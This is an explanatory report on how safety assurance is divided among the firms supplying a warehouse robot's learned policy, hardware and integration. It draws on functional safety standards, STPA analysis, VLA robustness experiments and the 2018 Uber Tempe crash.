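# Allocating safety assurance across a robot built from many vendors' AI components

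## The robot, its suppliers and the basic terms

Safety assurance is the work of showing, through analysis and evidence, that a machine puts people at no more than an acceptable risk. A company that designs a whole machine can do all of this work itself, but many new robots have no single designer. One firm sells the software that turns camera images into movement, another makes the arm, others make the wheels and sensors, and an integrator combines these parts into a product. The software is often a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Each firm can vouch for its own part, but some dangers arise only when the parts are combined.

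In a hypothetical case, a warehouse robot is lifting boxes off a pallet while a worker walks up to clear away the empties. Overnight, the software company sent an update that makes the arm reach farther out for low boxes. A laser scanner halts the robot whenever someone comes within a set distance, but the integrator chose that distance for the old, shorter reach. The corner of a box hits the worker in the ribs while the worker is still outside that distance. The scanner and the arm both worked as their makers promised, and the new software empties a pallet faster than the old. The software company didn't know the scanner's settings, and the integrator didn't know that the reach had changed.

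The robot is hypothetical and is the worked example from here on. It is an arm on a wheeled base that unpacks boxes in a warehouse, moving at up to 1.0 m/s, and workers walk up to it about ten times an hour. Six parties contribute to it.

| Party | Contribution | What it learns first hand |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The policy (the software that turns what the robot senses into movement commands), in a new version every month | The training data, and what changed in each version |
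| Arm maker | The arm and its motor controller | The arm's forces, speeds and stopping times |
| Base maker | The wheeled base with its drives and brakes | Braking distance under load |
| Scanner maker | The laser scanner | How often the scanner breaks, and which objects it misses |
| Integrator | The assembly, the scanner's settings and the connecting software | How the parts behave together |
| Warehouse operator, the deployer | The site, the boxes and the workers | What people actually do around the robot |

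### Robots on the market with several makers

The commercial robot most like the example is probably R-noid, a wheeled humanoid that packs orders and loads boxes. Robot.com makes the robot, and Physical Intelligence, a developer of robot foundation models, supplies the AI. Popa (2026) reported in *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* that fewer than 40 units were at work at a dozen customers. Kawasaki Robotics and Dexterity divide the work on a warehouse robot differently. Kawasaki supplies the arm technology, while Dexterity supplies additional hardware and all of the AI software, according to Evertiq's *Kawasaki Robotics partners with Dexterity to advance warehouse logistics* (2026).

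Skild AI sells only the robot's "brain" and makes no robots (Tutova, 2026, *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*). Its software runs on hundreds of machines at more than 60 companies, up from eight earlier in the year (Popa, 2026, *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*). The company's newest model, S1, is not yet deployed, and the target date for deployment is 2027 (Crow, 2026, *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*).

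Physical Intelligence's sales model blurs the line between supplier and customer. In *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the company announced a service that lets other firms upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower task), and run it over the network from the company's servers. The customer's data therefore shapes the policy, and the model vendor is no longer its only author. The company also advertises that it can update the underlying models rapidly. Updates can improve capability, but anyone who has just tested the old version may have to test again.

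Deployers may not own the robots they use. If trials succeed, the logistics company GXO plans to take up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids from Apptronik over four years on a robots-as-a-service contract, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

### How the policy moves the arm

The policy in the example robot is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. A VLA is a kind of foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks or robots. They usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In operation, the VLA runs in a loop.

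1. The robot collects its inputs: images from one or more cameras, a written instruction such as "unpack this pallet", and its own state. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models*, list what the state can include: the position, speed and torque of each joint, the pose of the tool, and how far the gripper is open.
2. A vision-language backbone, the part that came from web data, turns the images and the instruction into numerical features.
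3. A smaller network, the action expert, turns those features into movements. In the currently common design it starts from random noise and refines it over several passes into a smooth sequence, as Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *VLALagBench*.
4. The output is an action chunk, a short series of future actions, for example target positions for the gripper.
5. A low-level controller turns each action into motor commands. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes this split between the model and the controller. In the example robot the controller comes from the arm maker.
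6. After carrying out some or all of the chunk, the robot sends fresh images and the loop begins again.

The policy is a probability distribution π(Aₜ | oₜ), where the observation oₜ contains the images, instruction and robot state at time t, and Aₜ = (aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₖ₋₁) is a chunk of k actions. A model that starts from fresh random noise can produce two different motions from identical inputs, so one safe run is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

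Large models are slow, so they send commands in chunks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) collects the reported speeds. The model π₀ needs 73 milliseconds per chunk on a desktop graphics card aboard the robot and 86 milliseconds over Wi-Fi. Google's Gemini Robotics, with its backbone in the cloud, takes about 250 milliseconds end to end. Both still drive an arm at up to 50 commands a second because each chunk holds many commands.

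The drawback is that the robot acts on old images. Wen and colleagues call the average delay between taking an image and acting on it observation staleness. For a robot that pauses while the model computes, they calculate it as (H − 1)/2 + L control steps, where H is the number of actions the robot executes per chunk and L is the computing delay in steps. With 50 milliseconds per action, a 100-millisecond delay and five actions per chunk, that is 2 + 2 = 4 steps, or 200 milliseconds. The example robot can travel 20 cm in that time, and the worker is moving too. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) notes that executing more actions per chunk makes motion smoother but slows the reaction to changes.

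If the model runs on a remote server, every chunk also travels to the robot as a network message. The network then becomes part of the control chain, and its operator becomes one more party. *Act on the Low Frequencies* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this setup. Physical Intelligence has reported connectivity problems at some of its early customers.

### Hazard, risk and safety function

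A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as an arm swinging a heavy box. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the main standard in this area, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. Its introductory slides (IEC, 2022) define functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to the signals it receives. A padded gripper makes the example robot safer, but this isn't functional safety because the padding doesn't respond to signals. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, prioritizes this kind of inherently safe design over any control system.

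Safety functions handle the remaining risk. They are specified actions that keep a risk at an accepted level. The example robot's most important safety function is to stop, and stay stopped, when a person comes within a set distance. A scanner, a small safety controller and the brakes carry out this function. They form a safety layer that is separate from the policy and can override it. Engineers have to state what a safety function must do and how dependably it must do it.

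Engineers set the dependability target by scoring the risk. In a matrix on a poster from the safety-equipment maker Pilz, they grade the injury from 1 (first aid) to 4 (death, or loss of an eye or arm). They then add up scores for how often people are exposed, how probable the dangerous event is and how well a person could avoid harm. If the example robot could crush a finger, the severity is 3, and exposure more than once an hour scores 5. If the integrator rates both a dangerous movement and a successful escape as "possible", each scores 3, and the total of 11 at that severity requires SIL 2 or PL d. If the integrator instead rates the movement as likely and escape as impossible, the total rises to 14 and the target to SIL 3.

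Only the warehouse operator can realistically supply the exposure score. The probability score depends on what the policy does, which can change every month.

The safety integrity level (SIL) and the performance level (PL) are two scales for the same property. One of the two main machinery standards sets its targets in SIL and the other in PL, according to ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association. Both scales are based partly on PFH, the average hourly frequency of dangerous failures of the safety function.

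| PFH, dangerous failures per hour | SIL | PL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | – | a |
| 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 | b |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 | c |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 2 | d |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3 | e |
| 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 4 | – |

These are small numbers, but fleets are large. A robot that runs 4,000 hours a year with a stop function at the weak end of SIL 2 suffers, on average, one dangerous failure of that function in 250 years. A thousand such robots suffer four a year. With ten visits an hour, somebody will walk up to a robot whose stop function has died within about six minutes. (For functions that a machine needs less than about once a year, engineers use the probability of failure on demand instead of an hourly rate.)

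The PFH of a whole function is roughly the sum of the PFHs of its parts. If the scanner contributes 1 × 10⁻⁷, the safety controller 1 × 10⁻⁸ and the brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is well within SIL 2. The three suppliers' parts count toward the same limit, so someone has to track the total.

### Failures with and without a fault

A random hardware fault occurs when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. For example, a relay contact may weld shut or a sensor in the scanner may fail. Across thousands of units the fault rate is fairly stable, so the maker can measure it, and PFH calculations rely on this data. A second, independent channel helps a great deal because two relays rarely weld shut in the same hour.

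Systematic faults come from mistakes in design, software, installation or settings. For example, a programmer might mishandle a sensor message, or the integrator might type 0.8 m where the calculation gave 1.8 m. The fault produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur, and a second copy of the software contains the same mistake. Since no one can look up a failure rate for a typing error, standards deal with these faults mainly through rules for how people specify, write, review and test. The IEC's concept of safety integrity covers both random and systematic failures, so a low PFH alone is not enough to claim a SIL.

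A learned policy can also cause harm when nothing is broken and everyone has met their specifications, because its motion can still be wrong for the situation. In simulations by Wen and colleagues, a computing delay of 100 milliseconds lowered success rates even though every component was healthy. The rate fell from 71.5% to 40.5% on a task with a target moving at 0.1 m/s, a tenth of the example robot's top speed, and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another task. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. Popa cites Skild's own figures for S1, which are 96% on tasks from its training and 66% on others.

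These percentages count failed attempts at a task, most of which hurt nobody, and they are not measured per hour, so none of them is a PFH. Converting them to dangerous failures per hour would require knowing which failed attempts endanger a person and how often the risky situations come up at a given site. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes that catastrophic failures rarely appear in real-world training data, which leaves little data on the most serious failures. It adds that harm can come from a motion that breaks no physical limit, such as handing someone a knife in the wrong context.

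A vendor's main answer is to state operating conditions, meaning the tasks, places, people, loads and speeds for which it has assured the policy. Stating these conditions helps only if someone on site can tell when the robot is working outside them.

The parties will dispute which of these failures occurred, because money depends on the answer. In the opening scene, the model vendor would call the scanner distance a systematic fault by the integrator. The integrator would answer that the distance was right until the policy changed.

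### Knowing, testing and controlling a risk

Suppose workers in the example warehouse have started crouching behind half-empty pallets to cut the straps. The warehouse operator knows this, or at least its shift leaders do. The integrator could test for it because it has the assembled robot and could place a dummy behind a pallet. The model vendor could train the policy on such scenes, and the integrator could widen the scanner's field, but neither will do so until it learns of the habit. The scanner maker can state how well its product detects a crouching body, but it does not decide where the integrator mounts the scanner.

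Allocating assurance for a danger therefore means identifying which party can know about it, which can test for it and which can control it. With a single manufacturer, one firm can usually do all three. For the example robot, each of these abilities often belongs to a different firm, so assurance depends on what the firms are obliged to tell each other.

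## Finding the hazards that appear only after assembly

A firm can pass on a fact only if it knows the fact matters, so someone has to look for the hazards that assembly creates. This is usually the job of the integrator, the only party that has the whole robot. The integrator starts with the procedure designers use for any machine, then needs a second method to examine what passes between the parts.

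### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

ISO 12100 (2010) is the international standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. For the example robot, its procedure runs as follows.

1. The integrator sets the limits of the machine. These cover what it handles and who will be near it, how much space it and the workers need, and how long its parts last between services. The time limit here should arguably be one month, because a new policy arrives every month.
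2. It lists the hazards for every phase of the robot's life, including set-up, cleaning and clearing jams. The arm could crush a hand against the shelf, for instance, or drop a box.
3. It estimates each risk from the severity of the harm and its probability. Pilz's scoring matrix is one way to do this.
4. It decides whether the risk is acceptable.
5. If the risk is too high, it first tries to design the hazard out, for example by leaving a wider gap at the shelf. Next it adds safeguards such as the scanner. Signs and manuals come last.
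6. It goes round again, because a protective measure can bring a hazard of its own. A scanner that stops the arm may leave a heavy box hanging over a walkway.

Step 2 is difficult for an assembled robot. The standard has long lists of typical hazards, such as crushing and electric shock, and it tells designers to allow for failed components and software errors. Someone using those lists will find the crushing hazard at the shelf, but the lists won't prompt them to check whether the person who set the scanner was told about the arm's new reach.

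### STPA on one command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines the commands and information that pass between the parts. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it, and she and John Thomas explain the steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). They treat accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works. The analyst names the losses to prevent, diagrams who commands what and the information that comes back, looks for ways each command could be unsafe, and then works out how each unsafe case could arise.

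For the example robot, the loss is an injury, and the hazard is that the arm or its load hits a person. The diagram shows two chains of command. One runs from the warehouse operator's instruction through the policy to the arm's motors, and the other runs from the scanner through the safety controller to the brakes. No line runs from the safety controller back to the policy.

The analyst then considers what happens if a command is not given, is given, comes at the wrong time, or lasts for the wrong length of time. For "move the arm to the shelf", this yields at least seven unsafe cases.

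| Command | Situation that makes it unsafe | Missing information | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | A worker is crouching behind the pallet, out of the cameras' view | Where and when workers crouch | Warehouse operator |
| Given | The base is still rolling, so its speed adds to the arm's | The base's speed and braking distance | Base maker |
| Given | The new policy reaches past the distance the scanner allows for | The maximum reach of this version | Model vendor |
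| Not given | The arm has paused with a heavy box above a walkway | How long the gripper can hold that box | Integrator, which chose the gripper |
| Too late | A worker has stepped up to the shelf since the camera took its picture | The whole delay from image to movement | Integrator |
| Stopped too soon | The scanner halts the arm short of the shelf, and the next action in the chunk opens the gripper | That a stop has happened | Integrator, through the safety controller |
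| Kept up too long | The box has caught on the shelf and the arm keeps pushing | The force at the joints | Arm maker |

No part is broken in any of these cases, but each hazard can be turned into a written requirement. To keep the gripper from opening early, the integrator can require the safety controller to report every stop and the policy software to discard the rest of the chunk when a report arrives. Working alone, the model vendor and the maker of the safety controller would be unlikely to think of this.

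STPA gives no severities or probabilities, so the ISO 12100 procedure is still necessary. STPA's results also depend on who takes part. The crouching worker, for example, appears in the table only if a shift leader mentions the habit. An analyst also can't read through a learned policy's rules to find the situations in which it would send a bad command, so experiments are needed to find them.

### What the experiments measure

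Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Researchers take a policy that does well there, change one thing and count successes again.

Like the success rates quoted earlier, the counts measure task failure, not injury, and the scenes contain no people. An arm that freezes harmlessly and an arm that drops a mug both score zero, while an arm that completes the task by swinging through a spot where someone would stand scores a success. The experiments are still useful to an integrator because they show which details of the set-up a policy depends on.

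*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, including camera position, lighting and instruction wording. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed only the hardware and its settings. It ran nine policies through 881,500 simulated trials, with eleven kinds of change at five strengths. Average success fell from 93.2% with the original hardware to 91.4% with the mildest changes, 76.7% with the middle ones and 50.9% with the harshest.

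### A camera in a different place

A policy learns to connect what the camera shows with how the arm should move. If the integrator mounts the camera elsewhere, the same box appears in a different part of the image and the learned connection is wrong. When Fei and colleagues moved the camera that overlooks the scene, the success rate of Physical Intelligence's π₀ fell from 94.2% to 15.8%. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 59.7%, and a version of it without a wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%.

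Some of those shifts were large, up to double the original distance, but small ones can matter too. *AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) found that moving the wrist camera by 3 cm, which a knock from a pallet could do, can halve the success rate.

Newer policies perform better, though a changed camera position still causes many failures. A policy tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 96.75% on the standard tasks and 80.03% on the LIBERO-Plus variants without extra training. The one in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reached 98.3% under changed lighting but only 69.7% with a moved camera. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a real robot using an unfamiliar camera position hung headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts, even though its baseline policy had trained on several viewpoints. The paper's improved method succeeded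 in 14 of 30 attempts, and in 30 of 30 on the easier task of moving a laptop lid.

Training on varied scenes makes a policy more robust to the kinds of variation the vendor included, but not necessarily to others. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Cui and colleagues later found that the retrained policy did better than the ordinary one when they moved the scene camera, but no better when they moved the wrist camera, which the training had not varied. An integrator told that a policy is "robust to camera changes" should therefore ask which cameras the vendor moved and by how much.

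Heo and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and use a second model to redraw each image as if the camera were in its training position. Average success with a moved scene camera rose from 69.9% to 94.5%. The method works only if the integrator knows where the training cameras stood and what lenses they had, and the model vendor holds that information. Redrawing two views takes about 37 milliseconds. This delay doesn't lower scores on LIBERO because its standard objects stay still while the policy computes, but a worker walking up to the pallet would keep moving.

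### Commands that arrive late

The delay that matters is the total delay, which is longer than the computing time a model vendor is likely to quote. On the real robot in *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, the model took 76 to 80 milliseconds per observation, but the total delay was 122 to 140 milliseconds. The vendor can measure the computing time on its own machines, but only the integrator can measure the rest.

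Wen and colleagues found that stale images spoil precise placing, and that pauses while the model computes spoil tasks that need steady motion, such as pulling open a moving drawer. Letting the arm continue with old commands during the computation removes the pauses, but the arm then moves without a new check of the scene. The integrator may well be the one who chooses this setting.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the policy π₀.₅ with every command delayed by one, three or five control steps. The policy succeeded in 97% of undisturbed trials, but in only 72.5%, 63.5% and 35% of trials at the three delays, respectively. I would give the initial drop little weight, because the faintest image noise reduced success by about as much, which suggests that the test set-up lowered the scores.

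 The steep fall between one step and five is better evidence, and all seven policies in the study got worse as the delay grew.

Delay can also trigger a safety function. In tests on real robots, *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay to several methods of joining one chunk of actions to the next. Averaging overlapping chunks, a common method, made the arm oscillate so strongly that its protective stop activated.

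### Gains, units and a turned base

The arm's controller sets how hard to push toward each target position. A common rule is τ = Kp(q* − q) − Kd·v, where τ is the torque at a joint, q* the target position, q the actual position and v the speed. The gains Kp and Kd set the stiffness and the damping. Halving Kp halves the push from the same command, so the arm arrives late or falls short.

The model vendor may not know which gains were used to collect its training data. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) found that several large public robot datasets rarely record exact gains. The researchers had to infer the gains from how closely the arms followed their commands, and concluded that they were probably stiff.

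*Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (Hwang, Seo and Won, 2026) measured the effect of such changes on five policies. The numbers are successes out of 120 simulated trials.

| Set-up | X-VLA | π₀.₅ | OpenVLA | GR00T N1.7 | τ₀-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 116 | 108 | 96 | 113 | 116 |
| Controller gain halved | 117 | 23 | 82 | 104 | 115 |
| Base turned by 15° | 114 | 25 | 18 | 55 | 74 |
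| Different arm, same gripper | 106 | 88 | 37 | 99 | 98 |
| Different gripper, same arm | 3 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 15 |

Halving the gain severely degraded π₀.₅'s performance but didn't affect X-VLA's, so an arm maker can't say in general whether a change of gain is harmless. Running fewer actions from each chunk before taking a new image compensated for the gain error but not for the error from a turned base. X-VLA withstood the turn, probably because it outputs absolute positions, which let the controller keep correcting toward a fixed goal. The other four models output small relative movements, and their errors add up. For those four, Hwang and colleagues had the robot make six short test movements, measured where the arm actually went and corrected the commands to match. Successes rose to between 87 and 114. An integrator could make the same correction on site.

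The rate at which the controller accepts commands also matters. Cui and colleagues took policies trained at 20 commands a second and ran them at 5, and average success fell to 15.3%. At the normal rate, the arm completes about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrives, and the policy has learned to output larger movements than it needs. At the slow rate, the arm completes about 64% and overshoots, which is a hazard for anyone standing near it.

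Units cause a similar problem. Many policies output numbers on a normalized scale, and a small data file converts them into physical movements:

a = q₀₁ + z(q₉₉ − q₀₁)

Here z is the policy's output, and q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of the movements in a dataset. If those limits are −2 cm and 2 cm, an output of 0.8 means a movement of 1.2 cm. If a different file sets the limits at −5 cm and 5 cm, the same output means a movement of 3 cm.

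In *Same Weights, Different Robot*, Tai (2026) replayed recorded movements in simulation with a plausible but wrong conversion file from a related dataset. Successes fell from 28 of 28 to 2 of 28 on one set of tasks and from 26 of 26 to none on another. A replay can't correct itself as a live policy might, so these figures may overstate the loss. Tai's practical point still holds that the conversion file is part of the policy, and a firm that approves only the model's weights hasn't approved the movements. The integrator can also use the formula to calculate the size of the error before the robot moves.

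### A new gripper or a heavier load

Changing the gripper reduced success more than changing the arm did. Across three industrial grippers, none of the five policies succeeded more than 30 times in 120, although a scripted movement showed that each gripper could lift the bowl. To find out why, Hwang and colleagues simulated the new gripper's appearance with the old one's physics, and then the reverse. With the new appearance, X-VLA succeeded 0 times in 100 and π₀.₅ succeeded twice. GR00T succeeded 72 times with the new appearance and 29 times with the new physics. An integrator can't predict from the gripper's datasheet whether its appearance or its physics will cause a policy to fail.

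Even a change to the gripper's pads can create a hazard. Cui and colleagues enlarged the pads by up to 25%, which narrowed the 79 mm opening by only 2 mm. In one task, the policies still grasped a mug but dropped it on the way to the microwave. In a warehouse, a load that falls while the arm is moving can hurt someone.

A heavier gripper or box also increases the arm's stopping distance, because the brakes have more energy to absorb. Success rates don't measure this, so the robot could unpack pallets as well as ever while its stopping distance exceeded what the scanner is set for. The arm maker knows the stopping times for given loads, and the warehouse operator knows when heavier boxes start to arrive.

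An integrator rarely changes only one thing. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of several pairs of changes and found that it did worse than its results under the single changes would predict. For example, if one change alone left 80% of successes and another left 70%, independent effects would leave 56%, but the real figure would be lower. An integrator therefore can't multiply suppliers' separate test results together to predict how the assembled robot will perform.

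### The same instruction in a different room

The instruction "Put the empties by the door" is reasonable in a storeroom, but in the next bay the door is a fire exit. The arm makes the same movement at the same speed in both places, so the scanner won't stop it. Kim and colleagues call this kind of danger a matter of decision safety, as distinct from action safety, which covers collisions, forces and joint limits. One of their examples of decision safety is a rule against placing a soft toy on a hot stove. The warehouse operator knows which doors are fire exits, but the model vendor can't know this.

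An integrator shouldn't rely on adding a warning such as "but keep the fire exit clear" to the instruction without testing whether the robot follows it. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one set of tasks. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and policies often went for the soup anyway. Chen and colleagues added a single distracting clause to the instruction, and two of their seven policies fell to under 2% of their normal success, while the other five kept 60% to 73%. These policies were tuned for a small set of benchmark tasks, and others may follow instructions better.

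### Two safety features that interfere: the Tempe crash

Several devices from different makers can stop or slow the example robot, and these protective functions can interfere with each other even when each is sound on its own. For example, if the base brakes hard for an obstacle while the arm is holding a box far from the robot's body, the robot may tip over.

The best-documented case of such a conflict involves a road vehicle. On the night of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described the case in its 2019 report.

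Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The companies set both to switch off whenever Uber's system took control, for two reasons. Uber's added radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so the systems were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake at once.

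Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the system detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in that situation, to avoid braking for false alarms and give the human operator time to act. After that second, full braking could no longer prevent the crash, and for such cases the design called only for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown. The car was doing about 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

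The operator had been watching a television show on a phone and took the wheel a fraction of a second before the impact. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own automatic braking switched on, varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, but the margin is wide. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

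An STPA diagram of Uber's test car would have shown two controllers commanding the same brakes, with no rule for which took priority. Uber avoided the conflict by keeping Volvo's emergency braking off, which left a distracted operator as the only backup. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's braking command should take priority, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on during tests.

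## Choosing the safety standard and seeing whom it addresses

ISO 12100 applies to all kinds of machines, so its requirements are general. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also publishes standards for particular kinds of robot, each of which applies to certain firms and certain places. For the example robot, these standards place many requirements on the hardware makers, even more on the integrator, and none on the model vendor.

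Engineers sort machine safety standards into three types. ISO 12100 is type A, which covers general principles. A type B standard covers one aspect of safety or one kind of protective device across many machines, as IEC 61496 does for devices such as laser scanners. A type C standard covers one kind of machine. For machines built to it, its provisions take precedence over any type A or B provisions that differ.

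All these standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes them compulsory. For instance, the warehouse operator could require one in its purchase contract with the integrator. Many robot safety guidelines remain voluntary in the United States, while governments in Europe and Canada increasingly require specific measures, according to Robotics 24/7's *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards*. In the EU, following a standard gives a legal presumption of conformity only if the Official Journal cites that standard.

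On December 2, 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots and eight other mandatory standards, on subjects including mechanical and electrical safety (周 and 张, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, Xinhua news agency, 2026). The standards are still only planned, so the final requirements could be quite different.

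### Where the robot works and whether it can fall over

In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM recommends starting with how and where the robot will work. The integrator should first ask whether the public can get near the robot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) defines an industrial environment as a workplace that restricts public access, or where nobody would reasonably expect the public to be. The definition includes warehousing and logistics, so the example warehouse qualifies. The integrator should then ask whether the robot stays upright with the power off.

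| Place and robot | International standard | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial environment, robot arm | ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2 | Published in February 2025 |
| Industrial environment, driverless truck | ISO 3691-4 | Published in 2023 |
| Industrial environment, robot that must balance | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft |
| Home, shop or other place open to the public | ISO 13482 | 2014 edition current, final draft of the second awaiting approval |

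Medical devices and military robots fall outside all four rows. ISO is also drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which would set requirements common to industrial and service robots. Its scope excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers.

### ISO 10218, for the arm maker and the integrator

Part 1 of ISO 10218 covers the robot by itself, as an incomplete machine, and Part 2 covers the finished application. A bare arm has no gripper, task or surroundings, so its maker can foresee only some of the ways it might hurt someone. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) lists robot manufacturers, integrators, and health and safety bodies as the main groups concerned.

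Part 1 requires the arm maker to give its customers an instruction handbook covering topics including intended use, installation, stopping, functional safety, cybersecurity, and changing or adding component parts. An annex explains how to measure stopping time and distance, and the integrator needs these figures to set the scanner.

The 2025 edition is also much more explicit about safety functions. Part 1 now requires more than 20, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025). Roberta Nelson Shea works for the robot maker Universal Robots and leads the ISO working group behind the standard. Several of the functions in Part 1 would matter to the example robot.

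| Safety function | Effect on the example robot |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A worker presses a button and the robot halts |
| Protective stop | The scanner detects a person and the arm halts |
| Start and restart interlock | After a stop, the arm stays still until someone meets the conditions for restarting |
| Speed limit monitoring | The arm stops if it exceeds a set speed |
| Monitored standstill | The arm stays powered but must not move |
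| Stopping time and distance limiting | The arm never moves so fast that it would need longer, or farther, to stop than a set limit |
| Software-based limiting | The arm cannot leave a set space |

Software-based limiting could have prevented the injury in the opening case. If the integrator had limited the arm's space to match the scanner's distance, the arm would have stopped at the boundary even if the new policy had commanded the longer reach.

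Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes with different functional safety requirements and sets a force test for Class I. Nelson Shea writes that every manufacturer has gaps to close, and expects the 2011 edition to be withdrawn around spring 2027.

Part 2 applies to the integration work, whoever does it. Nelson Shea points out that many users buy the equipment and put it together themselves without realizing that Part 2 then applies to them. If the example warehouse bought an arm, a base and a policy and had its own engineers join them, it would take on the integrator's duties.

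The integrator must give the user a handbook for the whole robot cell, meaning the application together with its safeguards. Among other topics, the handbook must cover the intended use, limits on the range of motion, installation, set-up for first use, settings, maintenance, abnormal situations and remote interventions, and it must recommend training. Part 2 also requires the integrator to verify the settings of the safety functions, which for the example robot would include the scanner's distance.

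### The gap between the arm and the wheels

An arm on a wheeled base counts as an industrial robot under ISO 10218, but both parts of the standard exclude the hazards of the base's mobility. The base's speed can add to the arm's. If the base rolls at 0.6 m/s while the arm reaches forward at 0.4 m/s, the box approaches a worker at 1.0 m/s, but a speed limit applied only to the arm would cover only 0.4 m/s of that speed.

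Part 1 covers extra axes, such as a rail that carries the arm. Nelson Shea explains that manufacturers must now tell integrators how to make the arm's speed limit account for the movement of its base. A wheeled base raises the same problem, but the integrator has to solve it without help from either part. ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless trucks, and the integrator can use ISO 12100's general procedure for what remains.

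The U.S. R15.08 series for industrial mobile robots is a closer fit. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Part 1 covers the manufacturer's robot, Part 2 its adaptation to an application and site, and Part 3 the user's responsibilities. Nobody sells the example robot's arm and base as one unit, so the integrator probably has to act as manufacturer under Part 1 as well as integrator under Part 2.

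### Working beside people

In 2016, ISO published a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, on robots that share a space with people. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 moved most of that specification's requirements into Part 2, because working together safely depends on the application and not on the robot alone. A lightweight arm with rounded edges may be harmless when it moves cardboard, but not when it holds a knife. For the same reason, neither part of ISO 10218 uses the term "collaborative robot".

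Part 2 has requirements for three ways of working together:

- In hand-guided control, a person leads the arm by hand.
- In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops to keep a protective distance from people. A mandatory annex covers the distance.
- In power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, but only gently enough not to injure them. An advisory annex gives limits for two kinds of contact: clamping part of the body, and a brief knock from which the person can recoil.

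The example robot's scanner stop is a simple form of separation monitoring. The safety functions may sit in the arm, in a separate device such as the scanner, or in both, and the integrator must validate the combination. ISO no longer accepts describing even an arm as "collaborative", and a model vendor that advertised a "collaborative policy" would be making the same kind of claim.

### ISO 13482, and the same robot in a hospital or a home

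If a hospital buys the example robot to unload linen, ISO 10218 arguably still applies in a locked storeroom that only staff enter. It does not apply in a corridor with patients and visitors, because both parts of the standard exclude places open to the public. The integrator should then consider ISO 13482.

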